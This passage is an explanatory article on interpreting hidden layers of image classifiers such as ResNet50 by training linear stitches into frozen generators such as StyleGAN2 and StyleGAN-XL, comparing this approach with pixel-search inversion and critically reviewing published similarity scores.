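# Interpreting a neural network's inner representations by stitching them to a pre-trained image generator

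## Hidden layers, image generators and the idea of a stitch

Stitching a neural network to an image generator is a way to find out what the network still encodes about a picture partway through its computation. An image classifier turns a photograph into a label through a series of layers, and each hidden layer outputs a long list of numbers that people can't read directly. To stitch the classifier to a separate, pre-trained image generator, a researcher leaves both models unchanged and trains a small map that carries the numbers from one classifier layer into the generator. The resulting picture serves as a readable version of the numbers. It is harder to judge how far to trust the picture, because a good generator can add a lot of detail that the numbers didn't contain.

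### What the layers of a classifier compute

The network under study is called the source network, and in most of this work it is a convolutional classifier. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The layer slides every filter across its input, multiplying the weights by the values beneath them at each position and adding up the products. A large sum means that patch of the input resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A step called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. Some layers also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small window, which shrinks the grid of values. The next layer does the same to the result.

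A layer's activation is the set of numbers it outputs for one image. If those numbers are arranged in a spatial grid, the activation is also called a feature map. Each position in the grid holds a vector with one entry, or channel, per filter. A layer's representation is the general way it encodes images, as seen across many activations.

In AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that the early studies examined, the input is a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers. The filters of the first layer produce a 55 × 55 grid with 96 channels. After the fifth layer and its pooling, the grid is 6 × 6 with 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers. Three "fully connected" layers follow, in which every unit draws on the whole grid. The last has 1,000 outputs, one for each class in the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The patch of the image that each number depends on grows from 11 pixels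 wide in the first layer to 195 pixels wide after the fifth layer's pooling.

An image loses detail as it passes through a network's layers. ReLU turns both −3 and −7 into 0, max pooling drops the position of the largest value within its window, and a layer with fewer outputs than inputs usually cannot keep everything. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this loss in nine ImageNet classifiers. They fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each layer's input from its output and recorded the share of variance it recovered. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, that share fell from about 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end in seven of the nine networks. The amount a layer compresses its input predicted the loss more consistently than its depth did. Each figure compares a layer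 only with its own input, so it does not show how much of the original photograph survives.

Architecture only partly explains the lost detail. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) compared an unchanged AlexNet with a version whose weights they retrained for reconstruction. They could rebuild the input almost perfectly from the fifth layer of the retrained version. The layer can therefore hold the detail, but a network trained on labels isn't optimized to keep it.

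An invariance is a property of the input that can change without changing the activation. For example, a max-pooling window over four pixels outputs 9 for both (9, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 9, 0). The position of the bright pixel can't be recovered from the output, so the layer is invariant to that pixel's position within the window.

In trained networks, invariance is mostly approximate. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) flipped images left to right and counted the AlexNet channels that could be treated as unchanged, apart from moving to mirrored positions, without much harm to classification. These made up 54% of channels in the first layer and 99.6% in the fifth. For upside-down flips, which are rare in photographs, the fifth-layer figure was only 18%.

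### Generators

A generator here is a model already trained to produce images. It builds each image from a latent code, a vector that may be random or come from another input. Three generator designs recur in stitching work.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. After training, the generator alone can turn new random numbers into an image in one pass.

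An autoencoder learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, often guided by a condition such as a text prompt. Latent diffusion models do this in the compressed code space of an autoencoder, whose decoder then produces the pixels. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) calls latent diffusion models the standard architecture for image generation. Flow matching is a closely related method in which a network learns the velocity that carries a random starting point to an image.

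A trained generator of any design is biased towards some images before it receives any activation, and this bias is called the generator prior. For example, a GAN trained on animal faces will tend to return animal faces.

### Notation

Cut the source network f at the layer of interest, so that f = Ψ∘Φ. Φ stands for the layers up to the cut and Ψ for the rest. An image x has the activation z = Φ(x). The stitch S maps z into the generator G, and the reconstruction is

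x̂ = G(S(z)).

If the stitch connects to the generator at a hidden layer, G stands for the part of the generator from there on. Φ, Ψ and G are frozen, meaning their weights do not change while S trains.

Faithfulness is how close Φ(x̂), the source network's activation for the reconstruction, is to the original activation z. Researchers sometimes compare x and x̂ in a test network instead, a second network that had no part in making the reconstruction, because an image can match the source network's activation through quirks of that one network.

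### Inverting a representation

The wish to turn activations back into pictures is older than the stitch. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated it as a search over pixels. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the image x step by step to make

‖Φ(x) − z‖² / ‖z‖² + λR(x)

as small as possible. The left-hand term is the mismatch with the target activation. R is a hand-made penalty on pictures unlike photographs, those with extreme pixel values or abrupt changes between neighbours, and λ sets its weight.

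They recovered recognisable photographs from the convolutional layers of an AlexNet copy, though these grew fuzzier with depth. The deepest layers gave several different pictures for one activation. For a flamingo, the pictures showed copies of the bird and its parts in different places and sizes, and the classifier represented them all almost identically. With a much weaker penalty, the search still matched the activation very well, but the result barely resembled anything natural. So even this earliest method needed the prior as well as the activation to produce a legible picture.

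Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a trained decoder, a network that takes the activation and predicts the image. They trained it to minimise the squared pixel error, for which the best possible answer is an average:

x̂(z) = E[x | Φ(x) = z],

the mean of all natural images that share the activation. Suppose that z fits equally well a photograph with a black dot on the left and one with the dot on the right. The decoder then returns two grey dots. Blur of this kind is informative, because it marks what the layer leaves open. The decoder was also fast, at about 5 milliseconds per image against 6 seconds for the pixel search. The cost moved into training: each layer needed its own decoder, and each decoder needed between 15 and 60 passes through the training images.

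The two methods produced different results for the same layers. In the pixel search, colour and position vanished from the deep reconstructions. Dosovitskiy and Brox roughly recovered both, even from the 1,000 class scores. When they tinted a photograph of a red apple green or blue, the tint appeared in the reconstruction. In another of their tests, most of the image information was in the small scores of classes outside the top five. This likely explains the different results, since a pixel search can get close to the target while missing small differences that a trained decoder can learn to use.

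The decoder also added content. It often coloured sky, grass and trees correctly, even though the descriptors were computed from greyscale pictures and contained no colour information. Anyone who saw only the output would have wrongly concluded that the descriptors encoded colour.

To get rid of the blur, Dosovitskiy and Brox's *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) added two demands to the pixel error. The output had to resemble the original in the features of a comparison network, and a discriminator had to fail to tell it from a real photograph. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, then put one of these generators to another use. They froze it and searched its input code y for an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron h, maximising

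Φₕ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where Φₕ is the neuron's activation. The search could now reach only images that the generator was able to make, and the results looked far more like photographs than those of earlier methods.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the pictures reflected the neuron or the prior. They trained classifiers in which half of the classes contained images that had been cut into quarters and shuffled, recoloured, or blurred. The same generator then produced cut-up, oddly coloured or washed-out pictures for the neurons of those classes. The pictures therefore reflected what the neurons had learned, even with the prior in place, at least for distortions this large. But image quality dropped when the classifier's architecture differed from the one the generator had learned to invert, and training a new generator for every network would have taken a lot of computation.

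Researchers have continued to train decoders for one representation. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) applies such decoders to newer vision encoders and finds that encoders trained on image-based objectives preserve more structural detail. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025) uses a diffusion decoder that produces many samples for one representation. Only what stays the same across samples counts as part of the representation, though this can wrongly include something the decoder adds to every sample. Much of the field has meanwhile moved away from interpretation. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) describe a setting in which a device sends a server activations instead of photographs, so that inversion counts as an attack on privacy, but they study it as a useful service.

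### Joining two networks

The word "stitch" comes from research into whether two separately trained networks encode images in compatible ways. Lenc and Vedaldi attached the lower layers of one classifier to the upper layers of AlexNet and trained a bank of linear filters, the stitch, between them. They called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs". Without the trained filters, such a hybrid got more than 99% of ImageNet images wrong, because channel 17 in one network need not represent the same feature as channel 17 in another. With a stitch after the first layer, the error fell to 43%, the same as AlexNet's. With a stitch after the fifth layer, it was 50% if the lower layers came from another ImageNet classifier and 65% if they came from a network trained to recognise places.

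Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) made this into a general procedure in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. Both networks stay frozen, and the stitch is deliberately limited to a simple family of maps. For convolutional networks they used a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same matrix to the channel vector at every grid position without mixing positions. The stitching penalty is the error of the best stitched network minus the error of the intact network that supplied the upper layers.

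The stitch must be simple because a powerful enough one could learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network with random weights to a trained one, and the added error was high, especially at deep layers. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be joined with at most 3% extra error. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks had similar representations, but later studies dispute that inference.

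### What a frozen generator changes

If an image generator replaces the upper classifier, the stitched network outputs a picture. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) does this with a frozen classifier, a frozen GAN and a single 1×1 convolution.

A stitch has far fewer weights to train than a full decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder for AlexNet's fifth layer has roughly 4.5 million weights, based on the layer sizes they list, while a 1×1 convolution from the same 256 channels to a generator layer with 512 channels has 131,072. Each new source layer needs a new stitch, but the generator doesn't change. Reconstruction takes one pass through each network, whereas the pixel search that Herdt and colleagues ran took 512 forward and backward passes. With one widely used GAN, their stitching method was on average 73 times faster than the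 search.

Pixel search tends to leave noise in the image, and a decoder trained on squared error blurs whatever it cannot determine. A frozen generator still produces clean, sharp images when the activation is vague, although Herdt and colleagues found that lighting and some of the colour were lost. With Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, viewers could tell from a blurred patch that the layer had lost information there, but they can't tell when a generator fills the patch with crisp fur.

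### Cosine similarity and FID

Two measures come up again and again in the experiments. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by direction and ignores their length. It divides the dot product by the product of the lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. For feature maps, Herdt and colleagues compute the similarity at each grid position and take the mean, so a reconstruction with the right content in the wrong place gets a low score.

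The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to grade GANs. They pass both sets through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and collect the activations of a late layer. They then summarise each set by the mean m and the covariance matrix C of those activations, and compute

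FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½),

where the subscript w marks the real images and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the layer had a single unit, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for one set and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for the other, the result would be 9 + (1 + 4 − 4) = 10. Lower is better, and two sets with the same statistics score 0. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images per measurement, and they showed that FID rises steadily as noise, blur or black rectangles spoil the pictures.

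FID compares the reconstructions with the originals as two sets, so the score would stay the same if every reconstruction were matched to the wrong photograph. A low FID therefore means that the reconstructions look realistic as a set. Measuring how faithful they are requires comparing each one with its original.

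## A linear stitch into a hidden layer of a GAN

Herdt and colleagues use the simplest stitch into a generator, a 1×1 convolution trained between a classifier layer and a hidden layer of a GAN. Their source network is ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier with four stages of convolutions called Layer1 to Layer4. Their main generator is StyleGAN2, which starts from a 4 × 4 grid and repeatedly doubles its width and height until it reaches the size of the image. They also tried BigGAN and ran a separate experiment on microscope scans of tissue.

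### From activation to picture

A 224 × 224 photograph of a leopard with three colour channels contains 150,528 numbers. By the end of Layer3, ResNet50 has halved the grid's width and height four times, to 14 × 14, but each position holds 1,024 channels, which makes 200,704 numbers in total. This is more than the photograph had, so if the exact position of the leopard's spots is lost here, the reason isn't that the layer has too few numbers to hold it.

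At each position (i, j) the stitch computes

uᵢⱼ = W zᵢⱼ + b,

where zᵢⱼ is the vector of 1,024 channels, W is a matrix with 512 rows and 1,024 columns, and b is an optional offset. The result still has a 14 × 14 grid, while the target, a StyleGAN2 layer named b32.conv0, has a 32 × 32 grid. Herdt and colleagues close the gap with nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies each vector into a block two or three positions wide and two or three high. The enlarged grid takes the place of whatever b32.conv0 would have output. The remaining layers double the grid four more times, to 512 × 512 pixels, and Herdt and colleagues shrink the picture to 224 × 224 so that ResNet50 can process it.

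The number 512 comes from the generator. In NVIDIA's *LN3Diff / nsr /networks_stylegan2.py*, a public copy of the StyleGAN2 code, a layer whose grid is r positions wide has 32,768/r channels, up to a maximum of 512. For r = 32 the formula gives 1,024, so the layer has 512 channels. W therefore has 1,024 × 512 = 524,288 weights, plus 512 if the stitch has an offset. In the same code, b32.conv0 receives a 16 × 16 grid and doubles it to 32 × 32, so a 32 × 32 activation can only replace the layer's output.

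With ResNet50's standard sizes and StyleGAN2's default ones, the four stitches look like this:

| ResNet50 stage | Activation (channels × grid) | StyleGAN2 layer | Its output (channels × grid) | Weights in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer1 | 256 × 56 × 56 | b128.conv0 | 256 × 128 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Layer2 | 512 × 28 × 28 | b64.conv0 | 512 × 64 × 64 | 262,144 |
| Layer3 | 1,024 × 14 × 14 | b32.conv0 | 512 × 32 × 32 | 524,288 |
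| Layer4 | 2,048 × 7 × 7 | b16.conv0 | 512 × 16 × 16 | 1,048,576 |

At Layer3, W has half as many rows as columns, so it maps at least 512 independent directions of the activation to zero. Changing the activation along any of them does not change the picture. At Layer4, W maps at least 1,536 of 2,048 independent directions to zero. Real activations may hardly vary along these directions, in which case little information is lost. But two activations can differ in a way that matters to the classifier and still produce the same picture.

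The picture also depends on random numbers unrelated to the leopard. StyleGAN2 turns a random vector into a "style", which rescales the channels at every convolution, and it adds a little random noise at each position. Both still affect the layers after the stitched activation is inserted. In NVIDIA's code, each block of layers also produces a colour image, and the final picture is the sum of these images, enlarged to full size. Herdt and colleagues run the generator from a random seed and insert the activation partway through, so the coarse colours from the earlier blocks may remain in the result.

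This would fit the results of changing the seed. The first version of *Model Stitching and Visualization* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) decoded the same Layer3 activation with 31 different seeds. For one pale animal, some of the pictures kept the white coat and others didn't.

### Training on the source layer's error

To train the stitch, Herdt and colleagues feed the reconstruction back into ResNet50 and compare its activation with the original one. They minimise the L1 loss, the average absolute difference:

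L(W) = mean |Φ(G(S(z))) − z|.

The gradient of this loss passes back through ResNet50 and StyleGAN2 to the stitch. Training on AFHQ wild, a collection of wild animals' faces, took 30 passes through its 4,738 training images, or 142,140 images in all. Training on ImageNet took a single pass through 1,281,167 images, and training on the tissue scans took 240,000 samples.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoder on pixel error. Herdt and colleagues avoid a pixel loss because they expect deeper layers to discard details such as the position of each spot on a leopard's coat. Under a pixel loss, a smooth brownish coat might well score better than plausible spots in the wrong places. When the loss is computed at Layer3 instead, the spots only need to produce the right Layer3 activation.

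The drawback is that if Layer3 responds the same way to two arrangements of spots, the loss is the same for both, so it can't correct which one the generator produces. A low loss means that the picture contains what the layer responds to, but it doesn't limit what else the picture contains.

### Scoring in a second network

Herdt and colleagues compare their stitch with two versions of the older pixel search, each run for 512 steps. The plain version changes the pixels directly. The regularised version represents the image as a sum of waves, separates the colours statistically, and randomly shifts the image by up to one pixel at every step, which discourages noise.

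The search can change all 150,528 pixel values freely, so it can easily exploit quirks of ResNet50. Herdt and colleagues therefore score every reconstruction with a test network. For AFHQ and ImageNet they use ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and VGG19, an older classifier with a different design. They average the scores across 500 validation images each for AFHQ and ImageNet, and across 300 for the tissue scans.

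A test network can share the source network's quirks, and ResNet34 does. Both ResNets shrink their grids with "stride 2" convolutions, which move two positions at a time. A 1×1 convolution with stride 2 reads one position in every 2 × 2 block and skips the other three. In the backward pass the skipped positions receive no gradient at all from it. Larger filters skip nothing but still treat positions unequally. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a small example with the filter

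1  1
1 −1

moving across a 16 × 16 image in steps of two. If the quantity of interest is the sum of the outputs, each pixel's gradient is simply the weight that touched it. Three pixels in every block get +1 and the fourth gets −1, whatever the image shows.

A pixel search follows these gradients, which adds a grid of noise to the picture. ResNet34 samples on the same grid, so the noise barely lowers its similarity score. For Layer1 activations of AFHQ images, the plain pixel search has the best cosine similarity in ResNet34, at 0.974 compared with 0.954 for the stitch. In VGG19, which uses max pooling instead, the stitch scores higher than the plain search, at 0.801 compared with 0.722.

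A classifier doesn't need the grid. In the same 2024 work, Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first of ResNet50's stride-2 convolutions with bilinear downsampling between two ordinary convolutions, and trained the new parts to imitate the old ones. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.15% to 76.05%.

### Results on animal faces

The table gives the mean cosine similarity for AFHQ images, as Herdt and colleagues report it.

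| Source layer | Test network | Stitch to StyleGAN2 | Regularised search | Plain search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer1 | ResNet34 | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| Layer1 | VGG19 | 0.801 | 0.705 | 0.722 |
| Layer2 | ResNet34 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| Layer2 | VGG19 | 0.716 | 0.711 | 0.670 |
| Layer3 | ResNet34 | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.762 |
| Layer3 | VGG19 | 0.579 | 0.651 | 0.492 |
| Layer4 | ResNet34 | 0.527 | 0.697 | 0.341 |
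| Layer4 | VGG19 | 0.287 | 0.428 | 0.153 |

Herdt and colleagues describe the stitch as comparable in accuracy to the search. That seems fair for Layer1 and Layer2, but at Layer3 the stitch is clearly less accurate than the regularised search in both test networks, and at Layer4 it is much less accurate. The stitch's AFHQ scores are also slightly inflated, because they come from whichever training pass had the highest cosine similarity on the same validation images.

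These similarities shouldn't be read on a scale that starts at zero. The stages of a ResNet end in a ReLU, so their activations have no negative entries, and two such vectors can't have a negative cosine similarity even if they have nothing to do with each other. Herdt and colleagues provide a more useful floor: they copied activations straight into StyleGAN2 without a stitch. The pictures didn't resemble the originals, but they still scored 0.734 at Layer1, 0.540 at Layer2 and 0.309 at Layer3 in ResNet34. The stitch's 0.954 at Layer1 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and its 0.778 at Layer3 is more so. (A plain copy can't fit all of Layer3's 1,024 channels into the 512 of the target, so the comparison is cleaner for the first two layers, where the numbers match.)

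The stitch's clearest advantage over the regularised search is speed. Processing the 500 images at Layer3 in batches of 50 took 6 seconds with the stitch and 530 with the search. For one image at a time, Herdt and colleagues report 0.033 seconds against 11.6 in their supplement, so the stitch is fast enough for someone to explore a network interactively.

None of these times includes training. Training the AFHQ stitch took 142,140 forward and backward passes through ResNet50, as many as the search needs for about 278 images. Each training pass also went through the generator. The search is therefore a better choice for someone who wants to look at a dozen activations from one layer.

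In the first version of the paper, Herdt and colleagues also compared Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of channels is active together, summed over all positions. Two pictures with the same textures in different places have similar Gram matrices. At Layer3 the stitch scored 0.928 on this measure and the regularised search 0.925, although the search was ahead by 0.05 on position-by-position similarity. So the stitched pictures seem to contain the right textures, and part of the error seems to be in where those textures are placed.

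In reconstructions from Layer1 and Layer2, Herdt and colleagues' stitch preserves the actual fur pattern of a leopard, with slight blur at Layer2. The reconstruction from Layer3 is sharp again, but StyleGAN2 has made up a new fur pattern. The eight worst reconstructions from Layer3, which Herdt and colleagues show in the supplement, poorly reproduce in-focus backgrounds and the coats of white tigers.

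### Tissue scans

For the medical experiment, Herdt and colleagues used a segmentation network, which marks regions of a tissue scan by disease instead of giving the whole image one label. Its convolutional part is a ResNet34. They built their own GAN for this, which shrinks a 600 × 600 field of random noise and then enlarges it into a picture of tissue. Here the stitch had the highest cosine similarity at every layer:

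| Source layer | Stitch | Regularised search | Plain search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer1 | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.721 |
| Layer2 | 0.857 | 0.832 | 0.691 |
| Layer3 | 0.808 | 0.795 | 0.489 |
| Layer4 | 0.743 | 0.711 | 0.317 |

It also had the lowest L1 error throughout and ran on average 120 times faster than the plain search. The doctoral thesis *Towards transparent computer vision for deep learning in natural and histopathology imaging* (2026) repeats the 120-fold figure and again calls the quality comparable.

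Herdt and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test network. For the scans they used a ResNet34 with bilinear shrinking and no max pooling. Its grid doesn't coincide with the source network's, so the search's noise counts fully against it. This explains the plain search's collapse better than it explains the stitch's lead. VGG19 has no stride-2 convolutions either, yet when it was the test network, the regularised search still beat the stitch for deep AFHQ activations, by 0.651 to 0.579 at Layer3.

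The first version of the paper mentions another difference between the experiments, but only to explain Layer4. The tissue GAN and the segmentation network were trained on mostly the same scans, whereas StyleGAN2 was trained on images of wild animals and ResNet50 on a thousand kinds of object. Training the generator on the same subject as the source network could well account for part of the lead at the other layers too. Separating the two causes would require scoring the same tissue reconstructions in a test network with stride-2 convolutions, which outsiders can't do because the scans and models are not public.

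### Choosing the generator layer

Because a classifier shrinks its spatial grid and a GAN enlarges it, Herdt and colleagues match their layers by counting halvings from the classifier's input and doublings from the GAN's output. Layer3 of ResNet50 is four halvings from the input, so they stitch it into StyleGAN2 at b32.conv0, four doublings from the output. They also tried targets one or two steps to either side. The matched layer was best for the tissue scans and for Layer1 on AFHQ. For Layer2 and Layer3 on AFHQ, a target one step closer to the output (written "+1") did slightly better. The results support the rule only as a starting point.

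The choice changes how much of the picture the generator has to supply. The first version describes Layer3 reconstructions across the whole range from −2 to +2, but it probably reverses the signs, because the description seems inconsistent with the paper's own definitions. Herdt and colleagues report blocky pictures at −1 and −2, which they attribute to enlarging the activation's grid. At +2 they report realistic pictures with more invented content, including a wolf that looks more like a lion. But by their definition, the −2 target has an 8 × 8 grid, smaller than the activation's 14 × 14, while the +2 target has a 128 × 128 grid. Enlargement should therefore cause blockiness at +2, and invented content should be greatest at −2, where most of the generator's layers are still to come.

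At Layer4, the matched stitch fails on AFHQ. It renders a tiger as a sheet of tiger fur and a leopard as leopard fur, with no face. The Layer4 activations encode more than the kind of coat, but the stitch and StyleGAN2 fail to show it. The regularised search reached 0.697 from the same activations, compared with 0.527 for the stitch.

Tissue reconstructions from Layer4 still kept the general shape of the original. The first version suggests that this is because the generator and source network were trained on the same data. Grid size may also matter. At Layer4, a standard ResNet34 reduces a 600-pixel scan to 361 positions (19 × 19), while ResNet50 reduces a 224-pixel photograph to 49 (7 × 7).

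BigGAN fails one layer earlier. It is a class-conditional GAN, which takes a label such as "goldfish" along with its random numbers and feeds the label into its hidden layers. Herdt and colleagues leave the label out when they stitch. From Layer3 they got blue images that did not resemble the originals. The similarity on AFHQ was 0.316, about what copying without a stitch had achieved with StyleGAN2. The similarity rose to 0.724 with a target one step closer to the output.

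They think that the layers far from the output depend on the label and can't work without it. That is plausible, but the shift also changes how much of the activation is kept. BigGAN's pictures are only 128 pixels wide, so the matched target for Layer3 has an 8 × 8 grid, and nearest-neighbour scaling discards 132 of the activation's 196 vectors. One step later the grid is 16 × 16, and all the vectors are kept. This may account for some of the improvement after the shift, but the missing label is still the likelier cause of the failure, because losing positions would normally make the picture coarse, not blue.

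### Photographs of things the generator has never seen

The StyleGAN2 in these experiments was trained only on images of wild animals. NVIDIA says the public AFHQ Wild model was trained from scratch, so it had no earlier training on other pictures. Herdt and colleagues nevertheless used it to decode ResNet50's activations for ImageNet photographs of all kinds. With a stitch that was also trained only on wild animals, the similarity in ResNet34 was 0.926 at Layer1 and 0.833 at Layer2, close to the AFHQ scores. At Layer3 it was 0.557, compared with 0.778 for AFHQ.

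Part of that fall is unrelated to the generator. When Herdt and colleagues retrained the stitch on ImageNet, the Layer3 score recovered to 0.634, so the old stitch caused some of the fall. ImageNet photographs are also harder to reconstruct by any method, and the regularised search, which has no generator, gives an idea of how much harder. From AFHQ to ImageNet, the search's score fell by 0.022 at Layer1, 0.022 at Layer2 and 0.058 at Layer3. The score of the stitch, trained each time on the matching collection, fell by 0.023, 0.030 and 0.144, or about 0.001, 0.008 and 0.086 more. These differences are rough because cosine similarities can't strictly be subtracted like this, but the jump at Layer3 is large.

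The likely reason is the amount of work left for the generator. After b128.conv0, StyleGAN2 only doubles the resolution twice more and turns local features into edges and colours, which is much the same job for a teapot as for a lion. After b32.conv0, it has to fill in whole patches of surface, and it has only learned to do that for animals. A reconstruction from Layer1 therefore mostly shows what is in the activation, while one from Layer3 also shows a good deal of what StyleGAN2 learned from animal images.

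Herdt and colleagues draw a similar conclusion but support it with a comparison that their own results don't bear out. They write that StyleGAN2 beats BigGAN at the first two layers and becomes worse than BigGAN at Layer3, because BigGAN had learned from ImageNet. These are the ImageNet scores for Layer3:

| Generator and stitch | ResNet34, matched target | ResNet34, +1 | VGG19, matched target | VGG19, +1 |
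|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.376 | 0.676 | 0.213 | 0.440 |
| StyleGAN2, stitch trained on AFHQ | 0.557 | 0.583 | 0.361 | 0.374 |
| StyleGAN2, stitch trained on ImageNet | 0.634 | 0.669 | 0.421 | 0.449 |

BigGAN is far worse than StyleGAN2 at the matched target and comes out ahead only after the one-step shift. Even then, when both stitches are trained on ImageNet, BigGAN leads by only 0.676 to 0.669 in ResNet34, and StyleGAN2 leads in VGG19. With a spread of about 0.04 between images, this is a tie. The tie is still informative, since BigGAN had the right subject but also low resolution and a missing label, but it can't show how much the subject matters. The fall in StyleGAN2's scores is better evidence of that. The lead at the first two layers is weak evidence for a similar reason, because BigGAN's smaller grids discard positions there too.

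### Looking at the generator's own activations

If the stitch produces vectors that StyleGAN2 can use, it helps to know what images individual vectors in StyleGAN2 produce. Herdt and Maass (*Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, 2024) studied this without a classifier's activations as input. They generated an image with a GAN, took the channel vector at one position of a hidden layer, and copied it to every position of that layer. The rest of the GAN then turned this uniform grid into a picture. One forward pass is enough because a GAN's output is already an image.

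Herdt and Maass call a vector tileable if it gives a surface that repeats naturally, such as fur. A vector for an eye is not tileable. When they copied one to every position, the image showed one long, stretched eye at the top and fur below. When they placed the same vector only in blocks two or three positions wide, with the original activations in between, a grid of normal eyes appeared. An eye evidently needs contrast with its surroundings, so the vector at a single position doesn't fully determine what will be drawn there.

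To sort vectors automatically, they took 2,048 from a 16 × 16 layer of StyleGAN2 and made the uniform picture and the one with blocks for each. They then compared the two pictures in Layer2 of ResNet50, counting only the areas under the blocks. The vectors whose pictures were most similar were tileable, and those whose pictures were least similar were not.

Herdt and Maass also used these vectors to control where a GAN for tissue scans generates a particular tissue, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. They replaced the vectors in chosen parts of a 6 × 6 hidden grid with one that produces that tissue. The GAN generated the tissue in those areas and varied its details with the noise. This could supply segmentation networks with training images whose regions are already marked. StyleGAN2 is less suited to this method because its style input acts after the edited layer and also affects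 what a vector produces.

They suggest that findings about GANs may carry over to classifiers, since a linear stitch can connect the two. They don't test this, and the stitch only partly supports it, because it maps from ResNet50 to StyleGAN2 but not back, and at Layer3 it drops at least half of the directions. If a stitched Layer3 vector lands near StyleGAN2's vector for fur, that is a reason to think ResNet50 encodes something fur-like at that position. Confirming it would require changing the activation in ResNet50 and checking whether the classifier's output changes accordingly.

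## A linear map into the generator's latent code

Herdt and colleagues' stitch fails at the deepest stage of ResNet50, where a tiger comes out as fur with no face. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, start from almost the same place in the classifier but connect it to a different part of the generator. Their stitch, called a linking network, predicts the latent code from which the generator builds the whole image. They fit it by ordinary linear regression on images the generator made, so they know the correct latent code for each one.

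### StyleGAN-XL's latent code

The generator has to cover many kinds of object. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) extended the StyleGAN design from single subjects, such as faces, to all of ImageNet. A small "mapping network" turns 64 random numbers and a vector that stands for the class into a style code w of 512 numbers. The rest of the generator starts from a pattern of waves, and w acts at every convolution, as it does in StyleGAN2.

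The class label enters only through the mapping network, so a stitch that supplies w needs no label. This avoids the likely cause of BigGAN's failure.

For a fixed class, such as pugs, w depends on only 64 numbers, so its possible values lie on a curved surface with at most 64 dimensions inside a 512-dimensional space. A regression can output any point in that space, including points the mapping network would never produce, and StyleGAN-XL may not generate a sensible image from those.

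### Fitting the stitch

The activation comes from ResNet-50's penultimate layer, which averages each of Layer4's 2,048 channels over the grid. Wehrheim and colleagues call this vector r (z in the earlier notation). They draw a code w, generate the image, run ResNet-50 on it and record r. They collect 5,000 such pairs per class, all from images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. The stitch is therefore never fitted to activations from misclassified images, although people often want to understand a network's mistakes.

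The stitch is

w̃ = A r + b,

where A has 512 rows and 2,048 columns and b has 512 entries. The fit minimises the summed squared error over all n pairs:

Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − A rᵢ − b‖².

To solve this, append a constant 1 to every activation, so that b becomes one more column of A. Stack the activations into a matrix R with n rows and 2,049 columns, and the codes into a matrix T with n rows and 512 columns. The best weights are

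B = (RᵀR)⁻¹ RᵀT,

a matrix with 2,049 rows and 512 columns, or 1,049,088 weights. Each column of B is a separate regression for one of the 512 latent dimensions, with 2,049 unknowns, so the 5,000 pairs from a single class already outnumber them. (If some units never respond or duplicate each other, RᵀR has no inverse, and a pseudo-inverse takes its place.)

A toy case with two units, one latent dimension and no offset shows the arithmetic. Suppose that w sets the length of a dog's ears and that there are three training images:

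| Activation r | True w | Predicted w |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 8 | 7 |

Here RᵀR has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and RᵀT is (12, 9). The weights must satisfy 2a₁ + a₂ = 12 and a₁ + 2a₂ = 9, which gives a₁ = 5 and a₂ = 2. Each prediction is off by 1, so the total squared error is 3. Weights of 4 and 1 would fit the first two images exactly but miss the third by 3, for a squared error of 9. The two units together lengthen the ears by more than the sum of their separate effects. A linear map can't represent this, so least squares spreads the error over all three images.

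The real matrix A is the same size as the one in Herdt and colleagues' Layer4 stitch, so it also ignores most directions of the activation.

### Why a linear map might be enough

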